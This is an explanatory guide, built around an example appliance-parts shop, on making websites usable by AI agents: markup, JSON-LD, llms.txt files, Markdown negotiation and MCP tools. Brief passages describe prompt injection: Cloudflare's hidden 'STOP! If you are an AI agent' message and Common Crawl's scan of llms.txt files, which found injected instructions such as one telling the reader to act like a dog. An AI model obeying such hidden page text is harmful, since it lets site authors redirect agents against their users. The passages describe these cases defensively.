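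The server should send the important content in its first HTML response. *Can AI Agents Actually Use Your Website?*, a report by the company WordLift on its own tests, found that several tools labelled "browser" behaved like plain text fetchers, running no JavaScript and keeping no cookies. If the shop's product page loads its price with a script, such a tool gets a page without the price.

Crazy Egg's *A Step-by-Step Look at How AI Agents Browse and Act on Websites* says that most AI agents read only raw HTML. It cites an analysis of more than 500 million page fetches in which GPTBot never ran JavaScript. But GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler, which collects pages in bulk, whereas an agent that operates a real browser does run a page's scripts.

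A site's layout should stay consistent across pages. Kulikowski and More give the example of a shop whose "Add to cart" button moves depending on the product category. They also warn against transparent overlays, because an agent's visual analysis may discard whatever is underneath. Their minimum size for a control, 8 square pixels, is very low. Vardanyan's vision models often missed calendar cells that were 24 pixels, so a shop should make its delivery dates much larger than the minimum.

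No necessary action should depend on hovering. A menu that opens only on hover is missing from the screenshot and often from the accessibility tree, so the agent has no reason to hover there. A visible "Delivery options" button that opens the menu on a click works for both agents and people on phones.

Error messages should appear as text next to the field and stay there until the customer fixes the problem. An agent reading the accessibility tree can't detect a red border around the postcode box, but it can read "Enter a five-digit postcode" and correct the entry.

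Page addresses should keep working. Stable URLs are the only item marked "required" in the checklist in specification.website's *Agent Readiness*, which notes that a broken address invalidates citations, bookmarks and agents' stored copies. If the shop moves the page for P-1042, it should redirect the old address to the new one. Otherwise, someone who later checks an agent's purchase may be unable to find the page the agent used.

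### Product facts in JSON-LD

Schema.org is a shared vocabulary for structured data about things such as products, offers and events, and JSON-LD is a format for writing it. A site usually puts the record in a `<script>` element of type `application/ld+json`, where visitors don't see it. After an opening `@context` line that identifies the vocabulary as schema.org's, the record for the pump seal might continue:

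```json
"@type": "Product",
"name": "Pump seal P-1042",
"sku": "P-1042",
"offers": {
  "@type": "Offer",
  "price": "38.00",
  "priceCurrency": "EUR",
  "availability": "InStock",
  "inventoryLevel": { "@type": "QuantitativeValue", "value": 6 },
  "priceValidUntil": "2026-12-31"
}
```

This states the price, the currency, the number in stock and the date the price expires. It could also include the seal's dimensions or the dishwashers it fits. Schema.org also has terms for describing a purchase as an action, but an agent still needs a working page or API to place the order.

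An agent may never receive the JSON-LD record. Scripts don't appear in screenshots or the accessibility tree, so an agent that uses only those two can't read it. WordLift found that several extraction tools removed every script element, including valid JSON-LD, before the page reached the model. The shop should therefore put the same facts in the visible text and generate both from one database so that they stay consistent. Dates need particular attention. specification.website's *Machine-readable formats* lists forgetting to update dates as a common mistake with data feeds, and an expired `priceValidUntil` is just as misleading.

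### What happened when Merj mislabelled two buttons

Merj, a web consultancy that sells related services, began testing agents in November 2025. *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) describes 100 purpose-built tests, followed by runs on live pages, with multiple models and repeated attempts. Merj set the task and started the session, and the agent chose its own steps. Monitoring software recorded what the agent did, whether the intended change took place and where the sequence of steps failed.

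In one test, Merj gave two buttons misleading ARIA labels and asked agents to save a document. One agent clicked "Cancel" first in all 25 runs. Such a consistent failure is unlikely to be chance, and the agent probably relied on the label rather than the visible text. The result applies only to the version Merj tested, though, and Zecchini warns that a scenario that failed in December may pass today, while a new model may fail in new ways.

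Zecchini concludes that a large subset of agent failures comes from faults in structure, naming, state and feedback that accessibility work already addresses. Merj introduced the fault in the button test deliberately, so the test can't establish how large that subset is or how often real shops mislabel a button so badly.

He also concludes that a company can find out whether agents complete its tasks only by testing those tasks on its own site. This is sound advice, though it also suits a firm that offers such testing. Lighthouse, Google's page-testing tool, now has a score for agentic browsing. Cerovac (2026) notes in *Will agentic browsing scoring actually help accessibility for people?* that this score partly reuses the accessibility audit. An audit like that can find an unlabelled button, but it doesn't test whether an agent can complete a purchase.

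Ordinary traffic data won't show the problem either. Zecchini notes that an agent that retries a form eleven times may look like one persistent customer. The parts shop can run its own small test by asking two or three agents to order P-1042 ten times each on a copy of the site, then checking the orders recorded in the database.

### Controlled tests of better pages

Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026) ran the closest academic test to the parts shop in *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*. They built two versions of an online shop with the same products, prices, stock and checkout. The improved version had more ARIA labels, explicit product details attached to its buttons, and product data in JSON-LD and separate files. Three models attempted five tasks ten times on each version, for a total of 300 runs. Two people graded each run as a pass, a partial success or a failure.

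| Model | Pass, original | Pass, improved | Pass or partial, original | Pass or partial, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32% | 86% | 68% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 88% | 74% | 92% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 64% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All three | 49.3% | 89.3% | 78% | 91.3% |

The 40-point rise in passes shrinks to about 13 points if partial successes are counted. On the original site, agents often found the right product but reported it incompletely. The gains were therefore largest on tasks where the agent had to extract or compare product details, and one such task rose from 23.3% to 100%. A simple question about shop policy rose only from 73.3% to 80%, which could be chance. The improved site also cut the average number of steps from 9.31 to 6.49.

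There are several reasons to expect smaller gains on a real site. The original shop was a poor starting point because it kept its product data inside JavaScript. The improved one had extra evidence pages and clearer product information as well as better markup. Elnaffar and Rashidi didn't test these changes separately, so nobody can tell from their results whether the labels or the data files caused the improvement. They also set the models to give the most predictable output, so ten runs of the same task provide much less evidence than ten different tasks.

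*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same 2,910 small tasks, such as setting a filter or picking a date, and varied what the agents received. GPT-5 mini's success rate was 83.1% with a screenshot plus the accessibility tree, and 48.9% when it had only the screenshot and clicked by coordinates. GPT-5.4 did slightly better without the tree, at 83.8% compared with 81.5%. The tree helped more on cluttered pages. The study didn't compare good markup with bad, but a model that gains nothing from the tree would probably gain little from a tidier one. The shop's labels are therefore likely to matter most to customers whose agents run on small, cheap models.

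AudioEye, which sells accessibility services, reported the largest gain. *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026) reports that AudioEye ran 1,560 task attempts on six websites, and that completion on the least accessible one rose from 31% to 96% after repairs. A shop with only a few unlabelled fields should expect a much smaller gain.

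Tests on desktop software show more modest gains. In *Tactile* (2026), an agent given a tool for reading and using accessibility data improved from 45.2% to 55.3% on tasks where the applications supplied such data well, and from 27.8% to 33.3% where they supplied little. Both are relative gains of about a fifth. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) found that an agent completed fewer tasks and took longer when restricted to a screen reader than with its default access. Good markup works best on a page that also makes sense visually.

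### Problems that markup can't repair

Small error rates compound over long processes. Guan and colleagues calculate that an agent that gets each of five critical interactions right 80% of the time finishes the whole sequence about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). At 95% per step, a twelve-step checkout would succeed 54% of the time. These calculations assume that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one, so real agents may do better. Even so, removing four steps from the checkout could help more than perfecting the labels on all twelve. Replacing awkward controls also helps. In *ComponentBench*, agents' average success rate on sliders and drag-and-drop lists stayed below 60%, although people needed only a step or two, so the shop should let customers type a quantity. Some errors remain even on a good page. Elnaffar and Rashidi's agents sometimes chose the wrong product even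 though they had all the necessary information.

Good markup doesn't help an agent if a bot check stops it from loading the page. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) lists security rules, deliberate blocking and confusion with scrapers as the main causes. A shop that wants orders from agents should check whether its security service is blocking them.

The third problem is information that exists only in the browser session. If the shop stores the basket in a cookie, an agent that starts with a fresh browser finds it empty, and the customer can't open the agent's basket on a phone to check it. Zecchini notes that some agents instead take over a browser with cookies from an earlier human session. If the customer had already put a pump seal in the basket, the agent may add another and order two. Elnaffar and Rashidi gave every run a new browser profile,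 so their test couldn't have caught this error. To fix the session problem, the shop has to store the basket on its server under an identifier that both the customer and the agent can use.

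## Giving agents a starting page: index files, Markdown copies and discovery links

An agent visiting the parts shop needs to find out what the site is, where to find facts about a part, what it can do there, which rules apply and whom to contact if something goes wrong. A person gets most of this from the menu and the footer, and an agent can too, but it may have to load several pages or guess at addresses that don't exist. The shop can make this easier with a short index file, plain-text copies of its pages, and links that lead agents to both. These take little work to add, and coding agents already use them heavily on software documentation sites, but most index files elsewhere get no requests.

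### An llms.txt file for the parts shop

The best-known index file is llms.txt, which usually sits at the root of a site. It uses Markdown, a simple notation in which `#` marks a heading and `>` a quotation. The parts shop's file could be:

```markdown
# Example Parts

> Online shop for household appliance parts. Delivers within the EU.

Prices are in euros and include VAT. Prices and stock can change at any time. The customer must confirm each order before an agent places it. Rules for crawlers are in https://parts.example/robots.txt.

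## Products
- [Catalogue](https://parts.example/catalogue.md): All part numbers, with links
- [Compatibility](https://parts.example/fits.md): Which part fits which appliance

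## Orders
- [Tools for agents](https://parts.example/agents.md): MCP server and its tools
- [Delivery and returns](https://parts.example/delivery.md): Costs and deadlines
- [Contact](https://parts.example/contact.md): Email and phone for order problems

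## Optional
- [Repair guides](https://parts.example/repairs.md): How to replace common parts
```

The first line gives the shop's name and is the only line the format requires. The line starting with `>` is a summary, so an agent looking for car parts can tell that it should look elsewhere.

The next three lines state rules. Under the first, an agent should not rely on a price it read last week. The second requires the customer's confirmation, although only the shop's server can enforce that. The third points to robots.txt, the file that states which crawlers may fetch which parts of a site.

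Each `##` heading opens a list of links, and the note after each colon helps the agent choose one. The catalogue link leads to a page listing every part, so the index can stay short. The compatibility link could prevent the expensive mistake of ordering a seal that doesn't fit. "Tools for agents" links to a page that describes the shop's MCP server, and the shop should leave this line out until the server works. The delivery and contact links cover questions that come up after an order. By convention, an agent can skip the links under "Optional" if it needs a shorter text.

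Discourse's *Automatically generated llms.txt* shows a real file for a forum. The file lists an MCP server as the preferred way for agents to access the forum. Its guidance for agents that use the public pages is to search when they have a specific request to answer, and not to crawl the results.

### From the 2024 proposal to the 2026 revision

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, proposed the format in */llms.txt* in September 2024. Developers were already giving software documentation to language models, and he argued that a site's authors know best which pages a model needs. In his own project, a program read the file, fetched the linked pages and combined them into one long text. It could leave out the "Optional" links to save space.

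His revision of August 2026, *The /llms.txt file, v2*, drops that program. Agents now search the index themselves and fetch only the pages they need. When a site has several index files, the revision says an agent should use the most specific one that applies. For example, a file at `/repairs/llms.txt` covers the pages under `/repairs/`. According to *Changes* (2026), users most often asked for a way to find the index from any page without guessing its address, so the revision adds standard links for this.

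People confuse llms.txt with robots.txt because the names are similar. According to specification.website's */llms.txt*, whether a page is listed in llms.txt has no effect on who can access it. A shop that wants to keep a crawler out has to use robots.txt, which works only if the crawler obeys it.

A longer variant, llms-full.txt, puts the full text of a site's pages into one file. Mintlify, a company that hosts software documentation, developed it with Anthropic. The format can suit a small manual, but a large site's file may be too long for a model's input.

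### Markdown copies and content negotiation

A Markdown copy keeps a page's text and drops the menus, scripts and styling. Howard suggests publishing it at a predictable address, such as `/parts/P-1042.md` for the page at `/parts/P-1042`.

Content negotiation uses one address for both versions. The client states which format it prefers in a request header called `Accept`, and the server chooses the version to send:

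```http
GET /parts/P-1042 HTTP/1.1
Host: parts.example
Accept: text/markdown, text/html;q=0.7

HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: text/markdown; charset=utf-8
Vary: Accept
Link: </llms.txt>; rel="describedby"

# Pump seal P-1042
Price: 38.00 EUR, including VAT
In stock: 6
```

The `q` value is a weight between 0 and 1. This client accepts HTML but prefers Markdown, which has the default weight of 1. The `Vary` line signals to caches that the response depends on the `Accept` header. Without it, SSW points out, a cache may store the Markdown version and send it to the next human visitor, who would see plain text instead of a formatted page.

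A site owner may not have to write any code for this. Cloudflare's *Introducing Markdown for Agents* (2026) describes a setting that converts pages automatically as they pass through the company's network. But the conversion can fail without an error message. Mohanadasan, in *Cloudflare Markdown for Agents. I Tracked Every AI Request for 44 Days*, found that one of his sites still returned HTML because its server didn't state the length of each page in advance. Pages over 1 MB fail too. Roots' *Some SEO Plugins Claim Markdown for AI but Ignore the Accept Header* describes plugins that offer `.md` addresses but return HTML when a client asks for Markdown through the header. The owner can check with one command:

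```bash
curl -sI -H "Accept: text/markdown" https://parts.example/parts/P-1042
```

If negotiation works, the output includes `text/markdown`.

Checkly's *The Current State of Content Negotiation for AI Agents (Feb 2026)* (2026) reports that one page of the company's documentation took 180,573 tokens as HTML and 478 as Markdown. Few agents would save that many tokens by receiving Markdown, though. Checkly also describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, converts HTML to Markdown itself and has a smaller model summarise the result before the main model reads it.

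Checkly had seven coding agents fetch a page that displays the headers it receives. Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode requested Markdown. OpenAI's Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Windsurf did not, so a site that relied on content negotiation alone would have sent those four HTML in February 2026. These tools change quickly, and more of them may request Markdown now.

Mohanadasan logged 1,421 requests for Markdown on his own site between 7 March and 19 April 2026, about 32 a day. The largest group, 639 requests, came from clients identifying themselves as Chrome, and he attributes these to automated retrieval systems. Some may have come from coding agents instead, because Checkly found that Cursor and OpenCode also identify themselves as Chrome. The most requested page was a guide to setting up an MCP server, which a developer's agent would look for.

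### Links, well-known files, agent cards and skills

The `Link` line in the response above points agents that read headers to the index, even if they never parse the page. A matching `<link>` element in the HTML does the same, with `rel="describedby"` for the index and `rel="alternate"` for the page's Markdown copy. Request logs record who fetched a file but not whether a header led them to it, so they can't show how many agents follow these links. An ordinary link in the footer is a sensible backup.

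Cloudflare's own documentation pages contain a hidden message that begins "STOP! If you are an AI agent or LLM" and directs the agent to the Markdown version. Hidden commands are also a common method of prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text on a page as an instruction, so a cautious agent has good reason to ignore them.

Web standards also reserve the path `/.well-known/` for files about a site. Jesus and Morrison, in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, describe two that matter to agents. An API catalog lists a site's APIs and their documentation. An MCP server card, still a draft, gives a server's address, its tools and how to log in. In Cloudflare's spring 2026 scan of the 200,000 most visited domains, the two together appeared on fewer than 15 sites, while 3.9% supported Markdown negotiation and 78% had a robots.txt. Howard decided against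 using `/.well-known/` for llms.txt because it works only at the root of a domain, and many site authors control just one folder on a shared host.

An agent card is a JSON file that describes an agent's skills, address and login method so that other agents can delegate work to it through A2A, the Agent2Agent protocol. Only software that supports A2A has a use for the card. The parts shop needs one if it runs its own agent that can, say, negotiate a bulk order with a repair company's agent, but not if it only has tools.

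A skill file contains instructions for a particular job, such as setting up a monitoring check with Checkly's product. The developer usually installs it in a coding agent, so the agent doesn't have to find it on the web. Cloudflare has proposed a well-known address where agents could discover skills. It's not clear that skills work better than ordinary documentation. Wix's *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals* tested this and calls the answer "more complicated than we expected".

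ora's *What agents actually reach* (2026) provides some evidence on how often agents use these files. The company, which rates websites for agents, traced agents as they carried out tasks such as finding a product's price. The table shows how often they used each resource on sites that had it.

| Resource | Share of runs that used it |
|---|---|
| Documentation pages | 88% |
| Home page | 84% |
| llms.txt | 46% |
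| Files under `/.well-known/` | 34% |
| API description (`openapi.json`) | 17% |
| llms-full.txt | 5% |

Agents typically reached the home page on their first turn, llms.txt on the third and llms-full.txt on the seventh. Use of the API description rose to 72% on the one site that had all the files and linked them properly, apparently ora's own, but one site is too few to show that the links caused the increase. The 34% figure combines every kind of well-known file, so it can't show whether anyone reads agent cards.

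### How many sites have the file

Published adoption rates for llms.txt range from near zero to more than a quarter of sites. Ahrefs' *97% of llms.txt Files Never Get Read (137,000 Sites Analyzed)* (2026) covers 137,210 domains that use Ahrefs' web analytics. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers a random sample of hosts that the archive had recently fetched successfully, and also quotes rates from Sistrix and the Web Almanac. PPC Land reports two more counts, one by ProGEO.ai of Fortune 500 companies and one by Originality.ai, which tracks more than 3 million sites.

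| Count | Sites examined | Share with llms.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Ahrefs, May 2026 | Users of its analytics | 28% |
| Common Crawl, July 2026 | Hosts it could fetch | 11.7% |
| ProGEO.ai, March 2026 | Fortune 500 companies | 7.4% |
| Web Almanac, 2025 | Its own sample of the web | About 2% |
| Originality.ai, May 2026 | More than 3 million sites | About 1.2% |
| Sistrix | All websites | Under 0.005% |

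Most of the spread probably comes from the choice of sites. People who install Ahrefs' analytics tend to care about search traffic, and Ahrefs treats 28% as an upper limit. The dates matter too, because Originality.ai's count grew from 4,088 files in June 2025 to 36,120 in May 2026.

The measured adoption rate also depends on what counts as an llms.txt file. When Common Crawl requested llms.txt, 22.3% of the addresses returned a successful response, but only about half of those responses contained plain text or Markdown. Many servers send an ordinary web page for any unknown address, and others sent their robots.txt. Counting every successful response would have almost doubled the reported adoption rate.

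Many owners may not know they have the file. Common Crawl examined 584,107 files and found that 68% came from templates. The website builder Wix alone produced 41%. Files from the plugin All in One SEO had a median of 138 links and no summary, so they are closer to a sitemap than a selection of pages. Almost 23% of all the files had no links, which makes them of little use as an index. GoDaddy's files for parked domains, which advertise the domain for sale, all had a title and a summary.

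Common Crawl also searched the files for prompt injections. Ten matches fell into its strictest category, and four of those were genuine. All four appeared to be jokes or security tests, including one that told the reader to act like a dog and fetch another file. The search relied on fixed phrases, so it could have missed subtler attacks.

### Who requests the files

Ahrefs found that 97% of the valid llms.txt files received no requests in May 2026. The rest, on about 1,100 domains, received roughly 22,000 requests in total. AI crawlers, assistants and agents made 19.5% of these, or fewer than 4,300. AI bots also made no requests for llms.txt on sites that didn't have one, which suggests that they don't routinely check for it.

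Search traffic isn't a reason to publish an llms.txt file either. Google says in its guidance that its search doesn't use the file, although its Lighthouse tool checks for it. Ahrefs reports that Google's John Mueller called it a "temporary crutch" for coding tools. According to Chen in Mintlify's guide to the format, SE Ranking analyzed about 300,000 domains and found no correlation between having the file and being cited by AI.

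Agents appear to request llms.txt far more often on documentation sites. Chen reports about 10.8 million requests from agents for the file on Mintlify's sites in August 2026. Spread over the 9,000 or so sites in Mintlify's documentation index, that would be about 1,200 requests per site in a month, compared with an average of 0.6 for the files in Ahrefs' study. GitBook, another documentation host, found that agents made 51.8% of the intentional page reads on its sites during one week in spring 2026. Both companies sell documentation tools for agents and benefit from these numbers, but marketing alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

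Ahrefs probably undercounted coding agents. It classified visitors by the names their software sends, and Mintlify notes that OpenAI's Codex doesn't send an identifiable one. In Checkly's test, Claude Code sent the name of a common programming library. The undercount affects how the 22,000 requests divide between AI and other visitors, but not the 97% figure, which counts files that received no requests under any name.

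Index files are useful for documentation, as the format's supporters say, but the sceptics are right about ordinary sites. A developer's agent often needs a specific page from a large manual, and Mintlify links to the index at the bottom of every Markdown page. The parts shop has neither advantage by default, so if it only publishes an index, probably nobody will request it.

### Tests of whether agents do better

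Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, compared Markdown with HTML on its own documentation, using small Llama and Mistral models. The Markdown version took 68,855 tokens and the raw HTML 482,860. On a question-and-answer test scored by matching keywords, the models got 21.9% with Markdown and 4.9% with raw HTML.

Those scores mostly reflect how much text fits into a fixed space. Canonical gave each format the same number of characters, and the raw HTML was 5.6 times as long as the Markdown. If the models had 16,000 characters to read, as in one of Canonical's speed tests, they saw about 5.6% of the Markdown and 1% of the HTML. Most of the answers were probably missing from both. Plain text without tags scored 17.6%, so most of the gain came from removing clutter, and Markdown's headings and lists added little. The test didn't include an index file, so it doesn't show whether llms.txt helps.

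Mintlify tested the llms.txt index after the head of another company complained that Claude Code kept requesting documentation pages that didn't exist. Mintlify had removed the navigation from its Markdown copies along with the clutter, and agents were guessing addresses. Shah, an engineer at Mintlify, compared four versions of 20 documentation sites: HTML, plain Markdown, Markdown with a link to llms.txt, and Markdown with the whole index pasted into every page. Two coding agents answered five questions per site, three times in each format, for 2,400 runs.

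Chen reports that agents averaged 2.23 failed page requests per task with HTML, 1.42 with plain Markdown and 0.11 with Markdown that linked to the index. Across five models, agents used 26% to 60% fewer tokens with the linked Markdown than with HTML. Pasting in the whole index prevented the same errors but used more tokens than linking to it. Accuracy was between 94% and 99% in every format, so the index made agents faster and cheaper to run without making their answers noticeably more accurate.

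This is the best evidence for llms.txt, even though it comes from Mintlify, which generates the file for its customers. Mintlify published the benchmark so that others can repeat it. Shah writes that agents guessed more wrong addresses with plain Markdown than with HTML, but Chen's averages show the opposite. The two may have counted different kinds of failed request.

Cloudflare's own test provides much weaker evidence. Jesus and Morrison report that an agent used 31% fewer tokens on Cloudflare's documentation than it did on average on other companies' sites, and reached the right answer 66% faster. But the sites differed in many ways besides their index files, so the index files may not explain these results.

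All these tests used software documentation. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, say that advice such as publishing an llms.txt rests on intuition about how agents should behave. They studied 557 real coding sessions but could see only files inside the developers' projects, so their data can't show whether an llms.txt on a website helps agents. There is even less evidence for online shops.

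### What a small site should do first

The parts shop should start with the pages agents already visit and add the rest in this order:

1. Put ordinary links to the catalogue, delivery terms and contact page on the home page, and make sure they work without JavaScript. In ora's traces, most runs started there.
2. Serve or redirect the addresses that agents tend to guess. In ora's test, agents tried `/api` in about 11% of runs and found it in about 2%.
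3. Write the short llms.txt, link to it from the footer and add the `Link` header. Howard suggests testing it by giving an agent only this file as a starting point and asking questions about the site.
4. Turn on Markdown conversion if the host offers it, then run the `curl` test. Each Markdown page should keep a link to the index.
5. Add an API catalog or server card after the API or MCP server works.

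The first two steps also help human visitors. The third takes perhaps an hour, and after a month or two the shop can check its logs to see whether anything has requested the file.

An unmaintained index can also do harm. When the shop moves its compatibility table, an old link in llms.txt sends agents to an error page, or to an outdated table if the old page is still online. ora warns that agents tend to trust the first believable page they reach, so a wrong page can be worse than none. The shop should generate the file from the same database as its pages and check every link automatically after each change.

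The file can also contradict the rest of the site. Common Crawl found 32 llms.txt files with text saying its crawler was blocked. It could check 31 of the sites, and none of them blocked the crawler in robots.txt. If the parts shop copied a delivery price into its index, the index would contradict the site as soon as the price changed, so the example file links to the delivery page instead.

Large sites often make the index file too long. Prisma, which makes database software, had an index of about 116,000 characters, more than twice the limit in Mintlify's audit. When an index doesn't fit into an agent's input, the agent has to search it by keyword and may miss the right page. Cloudflare's documentation has more than 5,000 pages, so the company gives each top-level folder its own index and links to these indexes from the root.

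The last common fault is an index that lists actions the site can't perform. If the shop lists ordering tools but has no working server behind them, an agent wastes several steps before returning to the checkout page.

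## Designing the API and tools an agent will call, and testing them

An owner building an interface should start with what customers ask for, because an agent can't use a tool that doesn't exist. The parts shop can learn this from its search logs, orders and support emails. Suppose most customers want to find a part, check that it fits, order it, ask when it will arrive, and sometimes cancel. The four tools in the earlier example (`find_part`, `create_basket`, `add_item` and `place_order`) cover finding and ordering, so the shop still needs tools for the other three tasks.

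Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends starting with a few tools for the most valuable jobs and warns against giving every existing API endpoint its own tool. An ordinary program can check a long list of contacts one by one with very little computing, but a model has to read the whole list, so `search_contacts` is a better tool than `list_contacts`. For the same reason, `find_part` should search the catalogue on the server and return only the matches.

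Agents may not use tools even when suitable ones exist. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) tested agents that could either operate a screen or call MCP tools. Suitable tools existed for 230 of the 309 tasks, but an agent with a reasoning model called one on only 55 tasks, and an agent with a non-reasoning model on 32. The shop's ordinary pages therefore still have to work.

### An API, an MCP server or both

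Whether to offer an API, an MCP server or both depends on which agents visit. A coding agent with a command line can use the API directly, while an assistant that supports MCP needs an MCP server to connect to. The owner can serve both by keeping the rules for prices, stock and delivery in the API and having the MCP server call it. If the MCP server had its own copy of the rules, the two could charge different amounts for delivery.

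Token use is a poor basis for choosing between MCP and command-line tools. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) compared them using the same models and environments, and found that MCP used more tokens on some tasks and fewer on others. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the model Qwen3-14B used about 4,500 tokens per call with either one, but MCP used more tokens overall because the model made 57.1 calls per task with it and 46.9 with the command line.

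### The MCP call sequence

The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. In the version before it, Model Context Protocol (2026) explains, a client had to open a session first, which tied its later requests to one copy of the server. Now any copy can answer any request. An order from the parts shop goes like this:

1. The client sends `tools/list`. The server returns the tool definitions and a `ttlMs` value, which tells the client how long it can keep the list. In the specification's example this is 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes.
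2. The agent's software adds the definitions to the model's input, and the model picks a tool and fills in the arguments.
3. The client sends `tools/call`, and the server checks the arguments.
4. The server returns either a finished result or `input_required`, which means it needs something from the customer, such as a confirmation. In that case the client gets the answer and sends the call again with the answer attached.
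5. The client passes the finished result to the model, which calls another tool or replies to the customer.

The Model Context Protocol recommends that servers list their tools in the same order every time, so that model providers can reuse the part of the prompt they have already processed. A server may show different tools to customers with different permissions, but the list must not change as a side effect of an earlier call on the connection. The shop therefore has to list `place_order` even when the basket is empty, and return an error if the agent calls it then.

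Some clients still use the older version, but Model Context Protocol's TypeScript library can serve both versions from one address. The maintainers aim to publish the next version on 30 March 2027, according to the protocol's roadmap of 16 November 2026. They plan to redesign the format of tool results because developers have been confused by results that can contain both text and structured data. They also want clients to be able to discover tools as needed instead of loading the full list. These plans may change, which is another reason to keep the MCP server a thin layer over the API.

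### NLWeb's `ask` endpoint

NLWeb is an open project from Microsoft with one core method, `ask`, which takes a question in plain language. With ordinary MCP tools, the visiting agent's model chooses a function and fills in its fields. With `ask`, the site interprets the question. An agent could send the parts shop this request:

```json
{
  "query": {
    "text": "Which pump seal fits a D60 dishwasher?",
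    "site": "parts.example"
  },
  "prefer": { "mode": "list", "streaming": false },
  "meta": { "version": "0.55" }
}
```

The response lists matching products in schema.org's vocabulary, which the shop may already use in its JSON-LD. Every NLWeb site is also an MCP server that offers `ask` as a tool, so an agent that supports MCP needs no extra software.

Agent Community's *NLWeb documentation answers* describes an endpoint that can answer questions without a language model. The endpoint finds relevant passages in the site's published documentation and assembles them into a reply with citations. Each reply has a new `query_id`, which could help someone find the exchange later. The endpoint accepts up to 60 requests a minute from each network address.

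NLWeb's current specification is version 0.55, and few sites seem to use it. Lumar's *NLWeb endpoint* described adoption as "early pilots" in July 2026, with no sign of growth. The project's code repository had no tagged releases, and the specification website's security certificate expired on 4 August. A site owner can still try NLWeb with little effort, because Cloudflare's *NLWeb* documentation describes a template that crawls a site and sets up the endpoints.

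`ask` is a reasonable choice for questions about the catalogue. In Steiner and colleagues' shop test, the NLWeb agent did about as well as the MCP agent at less than half the cost. The shop should connect `ask` to the live database, as the project recommends, because a copied index could return last week's price. The shop should use a separate tool for orders, because they need exact fields for the part, the quantity and the total.

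### How many tools, and how broad

The evidence favours a small number of moderately broad tools. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (2026) tested nine models on interfaces that divided the same functions into different numbers of tools. Eight of the nine completed the most tasks with moderate consolidation. Consolidating beyond that increased failures, and the main difficulty was filling in the arguments correctly rather than choosing the tool. A single `shop` tool with an `action` field and thirty optional inputs would make the arguments even harder to fill in correctly.

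Even so, a single generic API tool worked very well for Bechard and colleagues. Their agents ran on leading models and used the APIs of well-known platforms, and those APIs were probably in the models' training data. The parts shop's API would be new to any model. A generic tool is also slow for bulk work, because the agent needs another model turn for every record. An agent with a command line can write a loop instead.

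Combining steps that always go together reduces the number of calls that can go wrong. *MCPAgentBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on everyday tasks. The average score was 91% when a task needed one tool, 71% when it needed two in sequence, and 50% when it needed more. Two independent calls that each succeeded 91% of the time would both succeed 83% of the time, so something besides the extra call made the sequences harder. The scoring was strict, though, because an agent usually had to match the expected tools and arguments exactly. The parts shop could let `create_basket` accept a list of items, so that an order for one seal no longer needs `add_item`.

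A few unnecessary tools mostly waste tokens. In *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), adding ten irrelevant tools lowered success by 0.5 percentage points and added about 5,300 tokens. Giving agents every available tool lowered success by 2.9 points and added about 16,900 tokens, or about 3 cents at $2 per million tokens. Both drops in success could be due to chance.

Very large tool sets do more damage. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that Qwen3-MAX took more than 100 seconds to produce a tool call with 120 tools attached, and more than 200 with 180. As tool definitions filled more of the input, the share of cases in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. The parts shop won't have 120 tools, but a visiting agent may be connected to many other servers. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* notes that tool definitions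 and results can take up more than 50,000 tokens before the agent reads the request.

### Tools written by people and by models

*The Tool Illusion* is the broadest controlled test of whether tools help agents that can also browse. Lou, Peng and colleagues tested five models in three agent frameworks.

Hybrid-Agent, the system from Song and colleagues' 2024 study, uses APIs written by people, with an average of 437 tools per site. In SkillWeaver, GPT-4o attempted tasks it had set itself and saved useful sequences of browser actions as tools, about 88 per site. WALT has only about 8 tools per site, which GPT-5-mini built around specific functions such as search. The table shows success on WebArena without tools and then with them.

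| Model | Hybrid-Agent (APIs by people) | SkillWeaver (tools by GPT-4o) | WALT (tools by GPT-5-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5% → 49.9% | 39.2% → 37.4% | 52.9% → 50.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3% → 38.9% | 26.0% → 27.3% | 46.2% → 46.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.1% → 22.5% | 11.0% → 13.1% | 24.4% → 28.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26.2% → 42.7% | 32.8% → 30.4% | 44.5% → 46.6% |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 16.6% → 31.2% | 23.6% → 22.9% | 35.3% → 40.2% |

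The APIs written by people raised every model's score by 12 to 20 points. On VisualWebArena, where many tasks depend on images, the gain was only 3 to 8 points.

Tools written by models mainly helped models weaker than the one that wrote them. In a test on WebArena's forum that varied which model wrote the tools, GPT-5-mini succeeded on 38.6% of tasks without tools, 31.6% with WALT tools written by GPT-4o, and 43.0% with tools written by GPT-5.

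However, the APIs and the model-written tools differed in how they worked as well as in who wrote them. The APIs sent requests straight to the site's server, while the model-written tools mostly replayed actions in the browser and could fail if the page wasn't in the expected state. The results are a good reason not to build tools from recorded clicks, but they don't show that a model would write a poor MCP server on top of the shop's real API.

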